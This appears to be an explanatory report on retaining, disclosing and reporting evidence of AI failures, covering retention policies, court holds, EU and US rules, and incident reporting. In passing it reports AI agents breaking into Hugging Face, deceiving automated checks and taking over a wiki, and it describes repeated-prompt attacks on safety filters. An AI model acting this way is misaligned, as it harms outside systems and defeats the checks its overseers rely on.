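| Consumers | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, or up to 5 years without identifying details if the user allows training | 18 months by default, with options of 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Temporary or unsaved chats | Up to 30 days | Deleted within 30 days for business users | 72 hours |
| Businesses using an API | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 90 days for flagged prompts, and up to 30 days for all prompts and answers on some advanced models |
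| Flagged or reviewed content | Longer if security or the law requires it | 2 years for the content and 7 years for the safety scores | Up to 3 years for consumer chats that a person has reviewed |
| Zero data retention | Available to approved customers, including for the newest models | Off by default for the most capable models, which have a 30-day minimum | Available, but some features still store data |

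These periods suit some investigations much better than others. Someone who falls ill a week after taking bad advice from a temporary Gemini chat may find that Google has already deleted the chat. Anthropic keeps safety scores for seven years, but they are of limited use because the flagged conversation can be deleted after two. For the remaining five years, an investigator could learn that software had flagged a chat but not what was in it.

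Flagging also does little to preserve evidence of a model's own mistakes. Anthropic's longer period applies to chats that appear to break its usage policy, and the building firm didn't break that policy when its agent paid a fraudster. A complaint would help more, because Anthropic keeps data linked to a bug report or a thumbs-down for five years.

Deleting a chat doesn't always erase every copy. OpenAI may keep a chat that it has separated from the user's account. Google keeps chats that its reviewers have read, even if the user deletes their activity, because it has disconnected those copies from the account. Removing the user's identity protects their privacy in one way, but it takes away their control over the copy.

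### Zero data retention

Some businesses can't let another company store their clients' medical or financial records. Under a zero data retention agreement, the AI provider doesn't keep the prompt or the answer after handling a request. Ezell and colleagues warn that this can make it impossible to fully investigate an incident. They suggest that strict rules about who qualifies for these agreements could at least reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse.

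OpenAI logs administrative changes, such as new users and changes to an organisation's settings, even for customers with zero data retention. An investigator could use these logs to find out who changed a setting, but not what the model read or wrote.

A customer who wants zero data retention can also leave data in storage without noticing. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists the features that a customer must avoid or switch off. Google's Deep Research agent stores prompts and results for seven days, and answers based on Google Maps leave data in storage for 30 days. Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* also gives a 30-day storage period for answers based on Google Search, while the equivalent feature on Google Cloud keeps queries for up to three days.

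OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on log retention in 2026. From June 9, Anthropic required businesses using its most capable models to accept 30 days of retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one works, and software that checks each prompt and then discards it can't detect the pattern. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic admitted that customers would dislike the rule and that it could hurt the business.

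On August 19, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer holds the content, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys that only the customer has. Software checks for patterns across requests and reports the type and severity of a suspected problem to OpenAI, whose staff can't read the conversations.

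Anthropic soon moved closer to this position. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it described a similar system in which businesses can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts and receive the warnings themselves. The company planned to introduce this system in phases from autumn 2026. Its current policy, *Covered Models*, keeps the 30-day minimum as the default but lets eligible customers use zero data retention with some of these models in the meantime.

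Both systems could catch misuse while protecting confidential data, but they leave much of the evidence with the customer. OpenAI tells customers to investigate alerts using their own records and lets them decide whether to share anything. The building firm removed the instruction that told its agent to check with a person, so it might prefer not to share the log that shows this. If it withheld the log, the model's developer would have trouble defending itself, and other customers might never learn about the weakness. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists incidents and appeals among the challenges such designs still face.

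Retention can depend on who sells the model. Google Cloud logs all prompts and answers for OpenAI's GPT Astra and Sol models for up to 30 days unless the customer gets an exemption, which OpenAI must approve.

### The New York Times and ChatGPT's deleted chats

A court can override a company's retention policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles, and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT reproduced them. In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including chats that users had asked it to delete. This was a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting records that may matter to a lawsuit or investigation.

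In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI argued that the demand was far too broad, rested on speculation about what the chats might contain, and conflicted with its promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users and most API customers. At a hearing on May 27, the court made clear that it did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. Customers with zero data retention were also unaffected, since OpenAI had no record of their chats to preserve.

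The newspaper had some reason to want the deleted chats. Someone who uses ChatGPT to get around a paywall may be more likely than other users to delete the conversation, so the surviving chats could understate how often this happens. But the order also preserved a vast number of conversations unrelated to journalism, from people who had no part in the lawsuit.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025. It still held some data dating from April to September, though it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Only a small legal and security team could open what remained. In October, OpenAI therefore still had copies of chats that some users had deleted that summer, expecting them to disappear within a month.

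The dispute then turned from keeping chats to handing them over. In November 2025, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing details that identified the users. OpenAI objected that almost all of them were irrelevant. It wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

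Keeping a random sample of logs is a sensible compromise for measuring how often something happens. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation out of every 100,000, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 examples, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%. But sampling is a poor way to preserve evidence of a single failure. If the building firm kept a random 1% of its agent's runs, it would have a 99% chance of losing the run in which the agent paid the fraudster.

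### What does the EU require?

The European Union's AI Act sets minimum periods for keeping logs from AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives, so that companies can spot risks and monitor the systems in use.

The article leaves most details open but is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other physical features. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result.

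Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 gives the deployer the same duty. The period must be longer if the system's purpose calls for it, but other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. EU privacy law generally forbids companies from keeping personal data for longer than they need it, so the six-month minimum doesn't allow a company to keep all its logs indefinitely.

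Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation and quality-management records much longer than logs, for ten years after the system goes on the market. This difference makes sense because documents mostly describe the system, while logs often describe the people who use it. Companies outside the law's reach could keep their change logs and old system prompts just as long, since these are small and usually contain little private information. Anthropic needed a record of a December 2024 patch to explain a failure in August 2025, but it didn't need eight months of customers' conversations.

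These duties were due to apply to uses such as hiring and lending from August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep API data for about a month, so a company that builds a hiring tool on one of their models will have to save its own logs to cover the six months the law requires. Even six months may be too short for some failures. An employer might notice that its software rejects too many older applicants only when it compares a full year's figures. The law also leaves out many systems that can do serious damage. The building firm's payment agent, for example, would probably not count as high-risk.

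### Is storage too expensive?

Ezell and colleagues mention storage costs as one reason companies delete logs early. If a company runs an agent one million times a day and each run produces an 8-megabyte log, it accumulates 8 terabytes of logs a day, or about 1.4 petabytes over 180 days.

Cloud companies have typically charged around two US cents per gigabyte per month to store data that customers can open immediately. At that assumed price, keeping logs for 180 days would cost $28,800 a month, or about a tenth of a cent per run. Keeping them for only 30 days would cost $4,800 a month, saving the company $24,000 a month but losing five months of evidence.

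Running the agent would cost far more than storing its logs. If the log is mostly text, 8 megabytes is about two million tokens. Even at an assumed 50 cents per million tokens, the model would cost $1 per run, roughly 1,000 times as much as the storage. Backups, security and charges for reading or moving the data would raise the storage bill, but even a tenfold increase would bring it to only about a cent per run.

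Cost is therefore a weak reason to delete text logs after 30 days, but a better reason to delete video. If the agent recorded its screen and each run took up 800 megabytes, the company would pay about $2.9 million a month for storage. It could delete the video early and keep the text, but an investigator might then be unable to tell what had been on the screen.

### What does each compromise give up?

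Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. The building firm could keep payment logs for six months and routine scheduling logs for 30 days. The weakness is that someone has to guess in advance where serious failures will occur. The riskiest uses also tend to involve the most sensitive information, so the people with the most to lose from a leak would have their data stored longest.

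A company can also freeze the relevant logs automatically when it suspects an incident. This avoids keeping everyone's data for months, but a freeze can't recover anything the company has already deleted. In the building firm's case, a freeze on day 45 would come 15 days too late if the normal period were 30 days. If managers can decide that an event is too minor to trigger a freeze, they can let damaging evidence expire without breaking any rule. A freeze triggered by any customer complaint would be harder to avoid, though it would preserve many logs that nobody needs.

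Redaction removes private details, but those details may be the evidence. If software had replaced every bank account number in the payment log with the word "account", the investigator couldn't have seen that the agent had swapped one number for another. The swap would have stayed visible if the software had used pseudonyms, always replacing the number ending in 2203 with "account A" and the one ending in 4471 with "account B". But someone may still be able to identify a person from the rest of the text. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

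Encryption can protect a complete log until an investigator needs it, and a company can split the key so that nobody can read the log alone. Suppose the key is a number from 0 to 99, such as 58. The company picks 73 at random and gives it to an auditor, then keeps 85 and destroys the original key. Adding the two parts gives 158, and dropping the hundreds gives back 58. Someone with only one part learns nothing about the key, because the other part could be any number from 0 to 99. Real keys are too long for anyone to try every possibility.

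If the key is split between two people, either can block an investigation by refusing to cooperate, and losing either part makes the log unreadable. The company could instead split the key into three parts, any two of which open the log, and have a court-approved trustee hold the third. No single holder could then block access, but more pairs of people could open the log improperly. OpenAI's planned system gives the key to the customer alone, which protects the customer's secrets from OpenAI but also lets the customer withhold them from everyone else.

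A company can keep a record of everyone who opens a log. Anthropic says that its staff can't read retained business conversations by default, that only a small group of approved reviewers can, and that these reviewers can't alter the record of their access. Such a record should discourage snooping, but only if someone checks it, and it can't undo a privacy breach. Strict access limits can also slow urgent repairs, as Anthropic's engineers found when investigating the bugs of August 2025.

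The building firm could combine several of these methods by encrypting its payment logs, replacing suppliers' names with consistent codes, and deleting the logs after 180 days unless someone complains. When the timber merchant complained on day 45, the firm would freeze the log and ask its auditor for the second part of the key. This would preserve the evidence without letting every employee browse the suppliers' emails. The firm would still lose the evidence of a fraud that took more than six months to discover.

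## Should internal messages and drafts be kept?

Investigators need emails, chat messages and drafts to learn what the people in charge of an agent knew, because the agent's logs can't show this. A Slack message sent at 3:45 a.m. showed how early Cruise's staff knew that their car had moved again after the crash. An earlier draft of Amazon's document on its outages listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but the later version did not.

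Internal messages and drafts can preserve details that finished reports tend to lose. Colleagues have to agree on a report's text, so they cut guesses and often the objections of whoever lost the argument. A message has a date and a sender, which makes it good evidence of when someone knew something. It is weaker evidence of motive, because people joke, exaggerate and leave out what the recipient already knows.

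### What did private records add in Musk v. OpenAI?

Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI let outsiders compare what people had said with what they wrote in private, though it concerned company decisions rather than a system failure. Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying a shared plan to keep it a nonprofit.

Parts of Brockman's private journal entered the public court file in January 2026, as Swift reported in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* (2026). *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Brockman wrote the question in its title days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. The entry shows that he was thinking about his own fortune around the time he gave that assurance. It doesn't prove that the assurance was false, since he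 could have wanted a billion dollars and still meant to keep his promise.

Other records supported the OpenAI board's brief public explanation for firing Altman. In November 2023, the board said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave no examples. In an October 2025 deposition, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was on that board, described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors before the firing. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Several witnesses at the trial, including former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

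The memo makes it hard to argue that the directors invented their reason afterwards. It is weaker evidence that the accusations were true, because most of its screenshots came from one colleague, Mira Murati. Sutskever testified that he sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. A copy survived, but the board could easily have lost the document that best explained its most important decision.

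The records helped both sides. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) reports that Musk's three days of questioning cast some doubt on his version too. No court decided whose version was right. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late and that the judge dismissed his claims on May 18, 2026.

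### When must a company stop deleting?

US law generally lets a company delete ordinary messages until it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. From then on it must preserve whatever may be relevant, normally through a legal hold like the one the court imposed on OpenAI in the New York Times case. The duty can begin long before anyone sues. Within hours of its car dragging a pedestrian, Cruise could have expected a lawsuit. If its Slack messages had expired after 24 hours, the one from 3:45 a.m. would have disappeared three weeks before California suspended the company's permits.

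Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what happens when a company loses electronic records it should have kept. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, lists four things the other side must show: the company should have preserved the information, the information was lost, the company did not take reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the other side shows all four, the penalty depends mostly on the company's intent.

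| What the judge finds | What the judge may do |
|---|---|
| Carelessness that did the other side no harm | Nothing under this rule |
| Carelessness that harmed the other side's case | Only what is needed to repair the harm, such as letting the other side tell the jury about the loss |
| Intent to deprive the other side of the information | Presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the whole case against the company |

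Before this version of the rule took effect in December 2015, several federal appeals courts let juries presume that lost records were unfavorable to a company even if it had only been negligent. *Rule 37(e): The New Law of Electronic Spoliation* explains that the presumption now requires intent, but that once a judge finds intent, the other side no longer has to prove separately that the loss harmed its case. The drafting committee wanted to stop companies from spending heavily to save everything for fear of a harsh penalty.

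The rule doesn't cover information lost before the duty to preserve arose, so a company that has always deleted its chats after a day may have very little left when something goes wrong, and face no penalty for it. An AI developer that wants to explain its failures therefore has to keep more than the rule requires.

### Google's disappearing chats

Google had a policy of this kind and kept it after lawsuits began. In 2008 its top lawyer, Kent Walker, told employees to think twice before writing about "hot topics" and announced that the company would keep fewer chats. According to Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, a critic's collection of court filings, one-to-one chats disappeared after 24 hours by default, even when the people in them were under a legal hold. Employees could turn the history on, but Google left them to judge which conversations mattered to a lawsuit. Google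 taught employees that off-the-record chat was "better than" email because the company did not retain it.

Few employees seem to have switched the history on. In a lawsuit brought by Texas and other states, the states' expert examined logs covering 21,269 messages, estimated that at least 18,566 (87%) were gone, and found no employee in those logs who had personally turned history on. The states also complained that Google did not place 61 of 202 relevant employees under a legal hold until 2022, more than three years after Texas first formally demanded information. These figures come from one side of the case, and nobody can now check how many of the lost messages were relevant to it.

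Three federal judges criticised Google's conduct, but only one, James Donato, penalised it. He presided over *Epic v. Google*, in which the maker of the game Fortnite accused Google of illegally monopolising the distribution of Android apps. After a pre-trial hearing on the chats, he found that Google had intended to keep them out of the case. His *Order re Google’s Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (Northern District of California, 2024) describes "a widespread understanding" at the company that employees should discuss sensitive topics in ways that evaded preservation. He allowed, but did not require, the jury to infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google. The jury found for Epic in December 2023.

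The US government brought the other two cases, over search and advertising technology. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in August 2024 that he was taken aback by how far Google had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote in April 2025 that Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable". Both judges ruled that Google had broken the law on monopolies, but neither imposed a penalty for the chats.

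The difference arose mainly because a jury decided the facts in Epic's case, while Mehta and Brinkema decided the facts in theirs. Donato had to tell nine jurors how to treat the missing evidence. The other two judges had already found against Google on the documents that survived, so presuming that the missing ones were unfavorable to Google would have changed nothing.

This reasoning makes sense in each case but gives companies a poor incentive. A company that deletes enough messages might win, and if it loses anyway, it faces no extra penalty for the deletion. Mehta noted that his case lacked the openly anticompetitive messages found in the earlier case against Microsoft, and thought Google had trained its staff "rather effectively" not to create bad evidence. An outsider can't tell whether staff never wrote such messages or the messages were deleted after a day.

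The penalty in Epic's case is also hard to measure, because the jury heard 45 witnesses, saw more than 300 documents, and might have reached the same verdict without the instruction. McKeown (2025) upheld the verdict on appeal in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, argues in its *Amicus Brief* that the deleted chats of at least one key executive would have helped show how Google's conduct caused its dominance.

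### Can a company hide a review behind its lawyers?

A company does not always have to show others the documents it keeps. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications in which someone seeks or gives legal advice. A related rule protects work that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Both protections have good reasons, since people need to be able to tell their lawyers the truth. Neither covers the underlying facts. A building firm could not withhold its AI agent's activity log by emailing it to a lawyer, but it might be able to withhold a report by its lawyer's expert explaining the log.

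Some people claim privilege without needing legal advice. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted that he had marked emails as privileged only to show they were confidential. According to Edelman, Google eventually withdrew or reduced its privilege claims on more than 40,000 documents in the advertising case.

A more respectable method is for a law firm to hire the investigators and receive their report. Capital One, an American bank, tried this after a hacker obtained data on about 106 million people in 2019. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to respond to such incidents. Its outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work, but with Mandiant reporting to them. When customers sued and asked for the report, the bank refused to hand it over.

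In May 2020 a magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, and a district judge upheld the order a month later. The main question was whether Mandiant would have written much the same report if the bank hadn't expected to be sued. The judges thought it would have, because the bank needed to know how the hacker got in either way. The bank had also paid Mandiant at first from a budget for business expenses, and had given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

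The ruling was a victory for the customers, but it could lead companies to protect themselves in court by learning less about their own failures. The more useful a report is to a company's own engineers, the harder it is to protect from disclosure, so a cautious lawyer will keep it away from them. For a 2023 article, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who work on data breaches. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted who in the company could see the findings, and sometimes asked investigators not to write a final report.

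Companies can also choose to give up the protection. Cruise published its law firm's report on the San Francisco crash, including the damaging messages. OpenAI, by contrast, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's firing and in March 2024 published only a summary of the firm's conclusions. Much of what the public has since learned about the firing came from the Musk lawsuit.

### Would people stop writing things down?

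The best argument against keeping messages is that people who expect a court to read them will write fewer, and write them less honestly. Suppose a tester thinks a new model feels slightly off, as some of OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o. If the tester says so in a chat and the company launches anyway, a lawyer may later use the message as proof that the company knew. The tester's manager might therefore prefer to discuss the concern by phone. The company would then have no record of the warning, and the people deciding on the launch might never hear of it.

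For decades, other fields have mostly handled this problem by keeping the information and restricting how others may use it.

| US protection | What it restricts | What injured people can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Air-accident reports | Nobody may use the NTSB's own report, including its probable cause, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages | The investigators' separate factual reports |
| Cockpit voice recordings | The NTSB may not release the audio, and publishes only the relevant parts of the transcript | The published transcript, and more if a judge decides that a fair trial requires it |
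| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA removes names, and the aviation regulator may not use reports to punish people, except for accidents and crimes | Evidence from any other source |
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Courts generally can't obtain safety reports and analyses that hospitals prepare for approved patient-safety organisations | Medical records and other evidence that exists separately |

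The NASA system grew out of a failure to share a warning. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same hill on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines' pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over the reports in 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually also avoid a penalty. NASA has since received well over a million reports, but air traffic also grew a great deal, so the total doesn't show how much the protection increased reporting.

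In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for mistakes they reported and kept their reports confidential. The country's air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year. Reports of aircraft that had come too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. This increase is more informative than the total because it compares the same kind of event before and after the law, and it is unlikely that controllers were making three times as many mistakes. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so the figures don't separate the effect of protection from the effect of compulsion.

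The evidence from medicine is weaker. In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient-safety organisation, and that nearly all of those found it valuable. This shows that hospitals like the arrangement, but not that it leads staff to report more mistakes or reduces harm to patients.

Legal protection for these records can burden injured people and their families. The family of someone who dies in an air crash can't show a jury the NTSB's conclusion about the cause, so they have to hire experts to determine it again. A patient may never see a hospital's own analysis of what went wrong in the operating theatre. Lawyers also dispute which records are protected. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital had to give a patient's family its reports of harmful incidents, because the state's constitution gives patients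 a right to them. The hospital had argued that the 2005 federal law kept some of them secret.

Families of air-crash victims can at least use the facts found by an independent investigation with the power to demand evidence. People harmed by an AI system usually have no such investigation. If legislators gave AI companies' reviews the same protection without also creating an independent investigator, injured people would lose the company's explanation and have no independent findings to replace it.

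These protections are also too narrow to support the objection. They apply mainly to what people say after something has gone wrong, or in the cockpit while it is going wrong. None of them lets an aircraft manufacturer delete an engineer's email warning about a part two years before it broke. The case for candour is therefore a good reason to limit how courts use interviews from a blameless review, but not to delete messages sent before the failure.

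### A rule for an AI developer

A developer could start by keeping, for three years, all work messages from anyone who can approve a launch, halt a test or change a model's instructions. It would also keep every channel devoted to a launch, a safety test or an incident, and every draft of a post-mortem or risk assessment. Three years is longer than California's usual two-year deadline for personal injury lawsuits. Everyone else's everyday chat could expire after 90 days. Software should sort the messages by person and channel, because Google's system failed partly because it relied on busy employees to sort them one by one.

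Storing the messages would cost very little, but reading them could cost a lot. The states estimated that the relevant employees in the Texas case exchanged up to 4 million chats a year. A lawyer who read 500 an hour would need 8,000 hours to read one year's worth. Searches and AI readers can reduce that time considerably, though the AI readers need checking. Employees would also lose some privacy, so the company should let them discuss personal matters in a separate app that it does not archive.

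A company should freeze all deletion for the people and projects involved when it receives a credible complaint of injury or a letter from a lawyer or regulator, or when staff trace a security alert to one of its own agents. No one should first have to decide whether a lawsuit is likely. Under the security alert rule, OpenAI would have frozen its on-call staff's messages on June 27, 2026, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The freeze should cover drafts and any personal phones that employees use for work.

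Neither the team whose work failed nor its managers should control deletion. The legal department shouldn't have sole control either, since Google's legal department helped write its memo. A records officer who reports to the board's audit committee could manage the retention periods, and lifting a freeze on deletion could require an outside auditor's signature. The officer should also keep a list of what the company deletes and when, so that an investigator can tell routine deletions from suspicious ones.

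After a failure, the company should have its engineers write a factual review as part of their normal work, knowing that a court may read it. Its lawyers can write their advice separately. This gives up some legal protection, but after the Capital One ruling a company can't count on that protection for a review it would have needed anyway. Managers can also promise not to discipline anyone for an honest doubt found in the archive.

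Staff can still avoid leaving a record by talking on the phone. A developer can limit this problem by requiring a written decision record before every launch. It could also follow NASA in letting staff report problems to an outside organisation that removes their names. But removing names could count as destroying evidence once a lawsuit is foreseeable, so this kind of channel is best kept for near misses, where nobody has been harmed and a lawsuit is unlikely.

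## When must a company report a failure, and what must it say?

The building firm that paid £18,200 to a fraudster would probably not have to report the failure to an AI regulator, even if it were based in Paris or San Francisco. The main reporting rules cover the most powerful AI models and uses that lawmakers class as high-risk, and most apply only after someone has suffered serious harm.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Account of causes | Can the public see it? |
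|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems (in practice from December 2027) | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National regulators, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | The company must investigate, and a draft form asks for possible root causes in the final report | No duty to publish |
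| EU Code of Practice, for the most powerful general-purpose models (voluntary, July 2025) | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | AI Office and, where applicable, national regulators | Root cause analysis by the final report | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, and some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | None | No, only anonymised yearly totals |
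| New York's RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | The same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A short description | Yearly reports from the office |

Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, because the EU's amending law of July 2026 postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk but did not name Article 73, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it has almost nothing to apply to until the classification rules take effect. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* that reporting starts when those rules do. They take effect on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI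 built into regulated products.

The act covers high-risk systems on sale before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the reporting duty for years if its developer made only small updates.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It doesn't specify a number of days, but the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) does. Signing the code can help a company show that it obeys the law, but creates no legal presumption that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and xAI signed the chapter that contains the reporting deadlines. Meta refused to sign, so it has not accepted those deadlines,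 though it must still report serious incidents.

The European Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice. A company's lawyers will probably share that doubt, since the form asks for the chain of events that led to the harm.

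California requires much less. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, says the state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that later learns more may file an amended report but doesn't have to, so the state may never find out why a model failed. The reports are exempt from public records requests. Officials may share them with legislators and the governor, though CalMatters (2025) notes that those copies may have trade secrets removed.

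New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended act instead adopts California's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, but gives developers three days to report rather than California's 15.

Under the EU code, the time limit starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report what they do. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the July 11–13 break-in at Hugging Face until July 20. If the code's five-day limit for cyberattacks applied, OpenAI would have had until about July 25 to report, two weeks after the break-in began.

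### May a company repair the system first?

Engineers usually want to fix a failing system immediately, but the fix can destroy evidence. OpenAI's responders erased its agents' first message board this way in July 2026.

The European Commission's *Article 73* text requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate without delay after reporting a serious incident. A provider must tell the authorities what it plans to do before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

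Suppose a hiring tool has been rejecting qualified older applicants. An engineer suspects one line of the system prompt, deletes it and runs the applications again. If the engineer has overwritten the only copy of the prompt, a regulator can no longer test whether that line was responsible. The provider should therefore have contacted the regulator before the engineer changed the prompt.

The rule requires notice but not permission, so a provider could inform the regulator in the morning and change the tool in the afternoon, before anyone has looked at it. Requiring permission would protect the evidence better, but the tool might go on rejecting people while the provider waited for an answer.

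It is also unclear to what extent the rule covers urgent repairs that are not part of an investigation. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the Commission's draft guidance as prohibiting such changes "during the investigation" unless the authorities know about them. Since the investigation must begin without delay, this reading would cover most repairs.

A provider can avoid much of the conflict by saving a complete copy of the system before changing anything, including the model's weights, the system prompt, the surrounding software and the settings. It can then repair the live version while investigators study the copy. The copy may still behave differently from the original. One of the faults that made Claude worse in 2025 appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on, so engineers could have moved the software to a test machine and found nothing wrong. A company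 that rents its model from another developer may not be able to save the weights.

The 2026 amendments give the EU's AI Office stronger powers. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the office can order a company to retain any data and documents needed to check compliance with the act, enter business premises in the EU, copy records and ask employees for explanations. These powers cover products whose maker also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face incident had none of these powers. However, the AI Office has them to enforce the act, and a failure can be worth studying even if the company broke no rule.

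### What do triggers based on harm miss?

A report would have been most useful before the Hugging Face incident. But when OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board on June 27, nobody had been hurt and no outside system was known to be affected, so none of the duties in the table would clearly have applied.

The break-in fits the EU code's category for cyberattacks fairly well. It fits California's law less well, because nobody died or was injured. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the break-in fell far short of that. It might still be reportable under the clause on models that deceive their developer. The agents did try to deceive automated checks, and because ExploitGym was a test of hacking, OpenAI could not easily argue that the test had been designed to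 provoke deception. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, which lawyers could dispute at length.

Many of the other most instructive cases would also go unreported. The Claude Code bugs mostly wasted programmers' time, and security researchers reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft before any attack was known. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the takeover fits neither the EU code's category for security breaches nor its categories for serious harm.

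Whether a failure causes serious harm is partly luck. Suppose an agent keeps making an error that seriously hurts someone once in every 1,000 times. There is a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that it will make the error 500 times without triggering a reporting duty that applies only after serious harm. The developer could learn from all 500 failures, but regulators and other developers could do so only if the developer told them.

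The EU code calls for data on near misses only when a company can reasonably connect them to a serious incident it is already reporting. A regulator would therefore learn of these near misses after the harm that earlier reporting might have prevented.

Lawmakers have reasons to keep triggers narrow. A death is much easier to define than an event that might have led to one, and a company facing penalties needs to know what it has to report. A small agency could also be overwhelmed by trivial reports. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) count events that could have caused harm as incidents, and their framework starts with the policy goal of the reporting system. An agency that has to organise an emergency response needs a few urgent reports, while one that wants to learn why models fail needs many small ones and doesn't need them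 within 15 days. A law could keep the short deadlines for serious harm and collect near misses in a quarterly batch.

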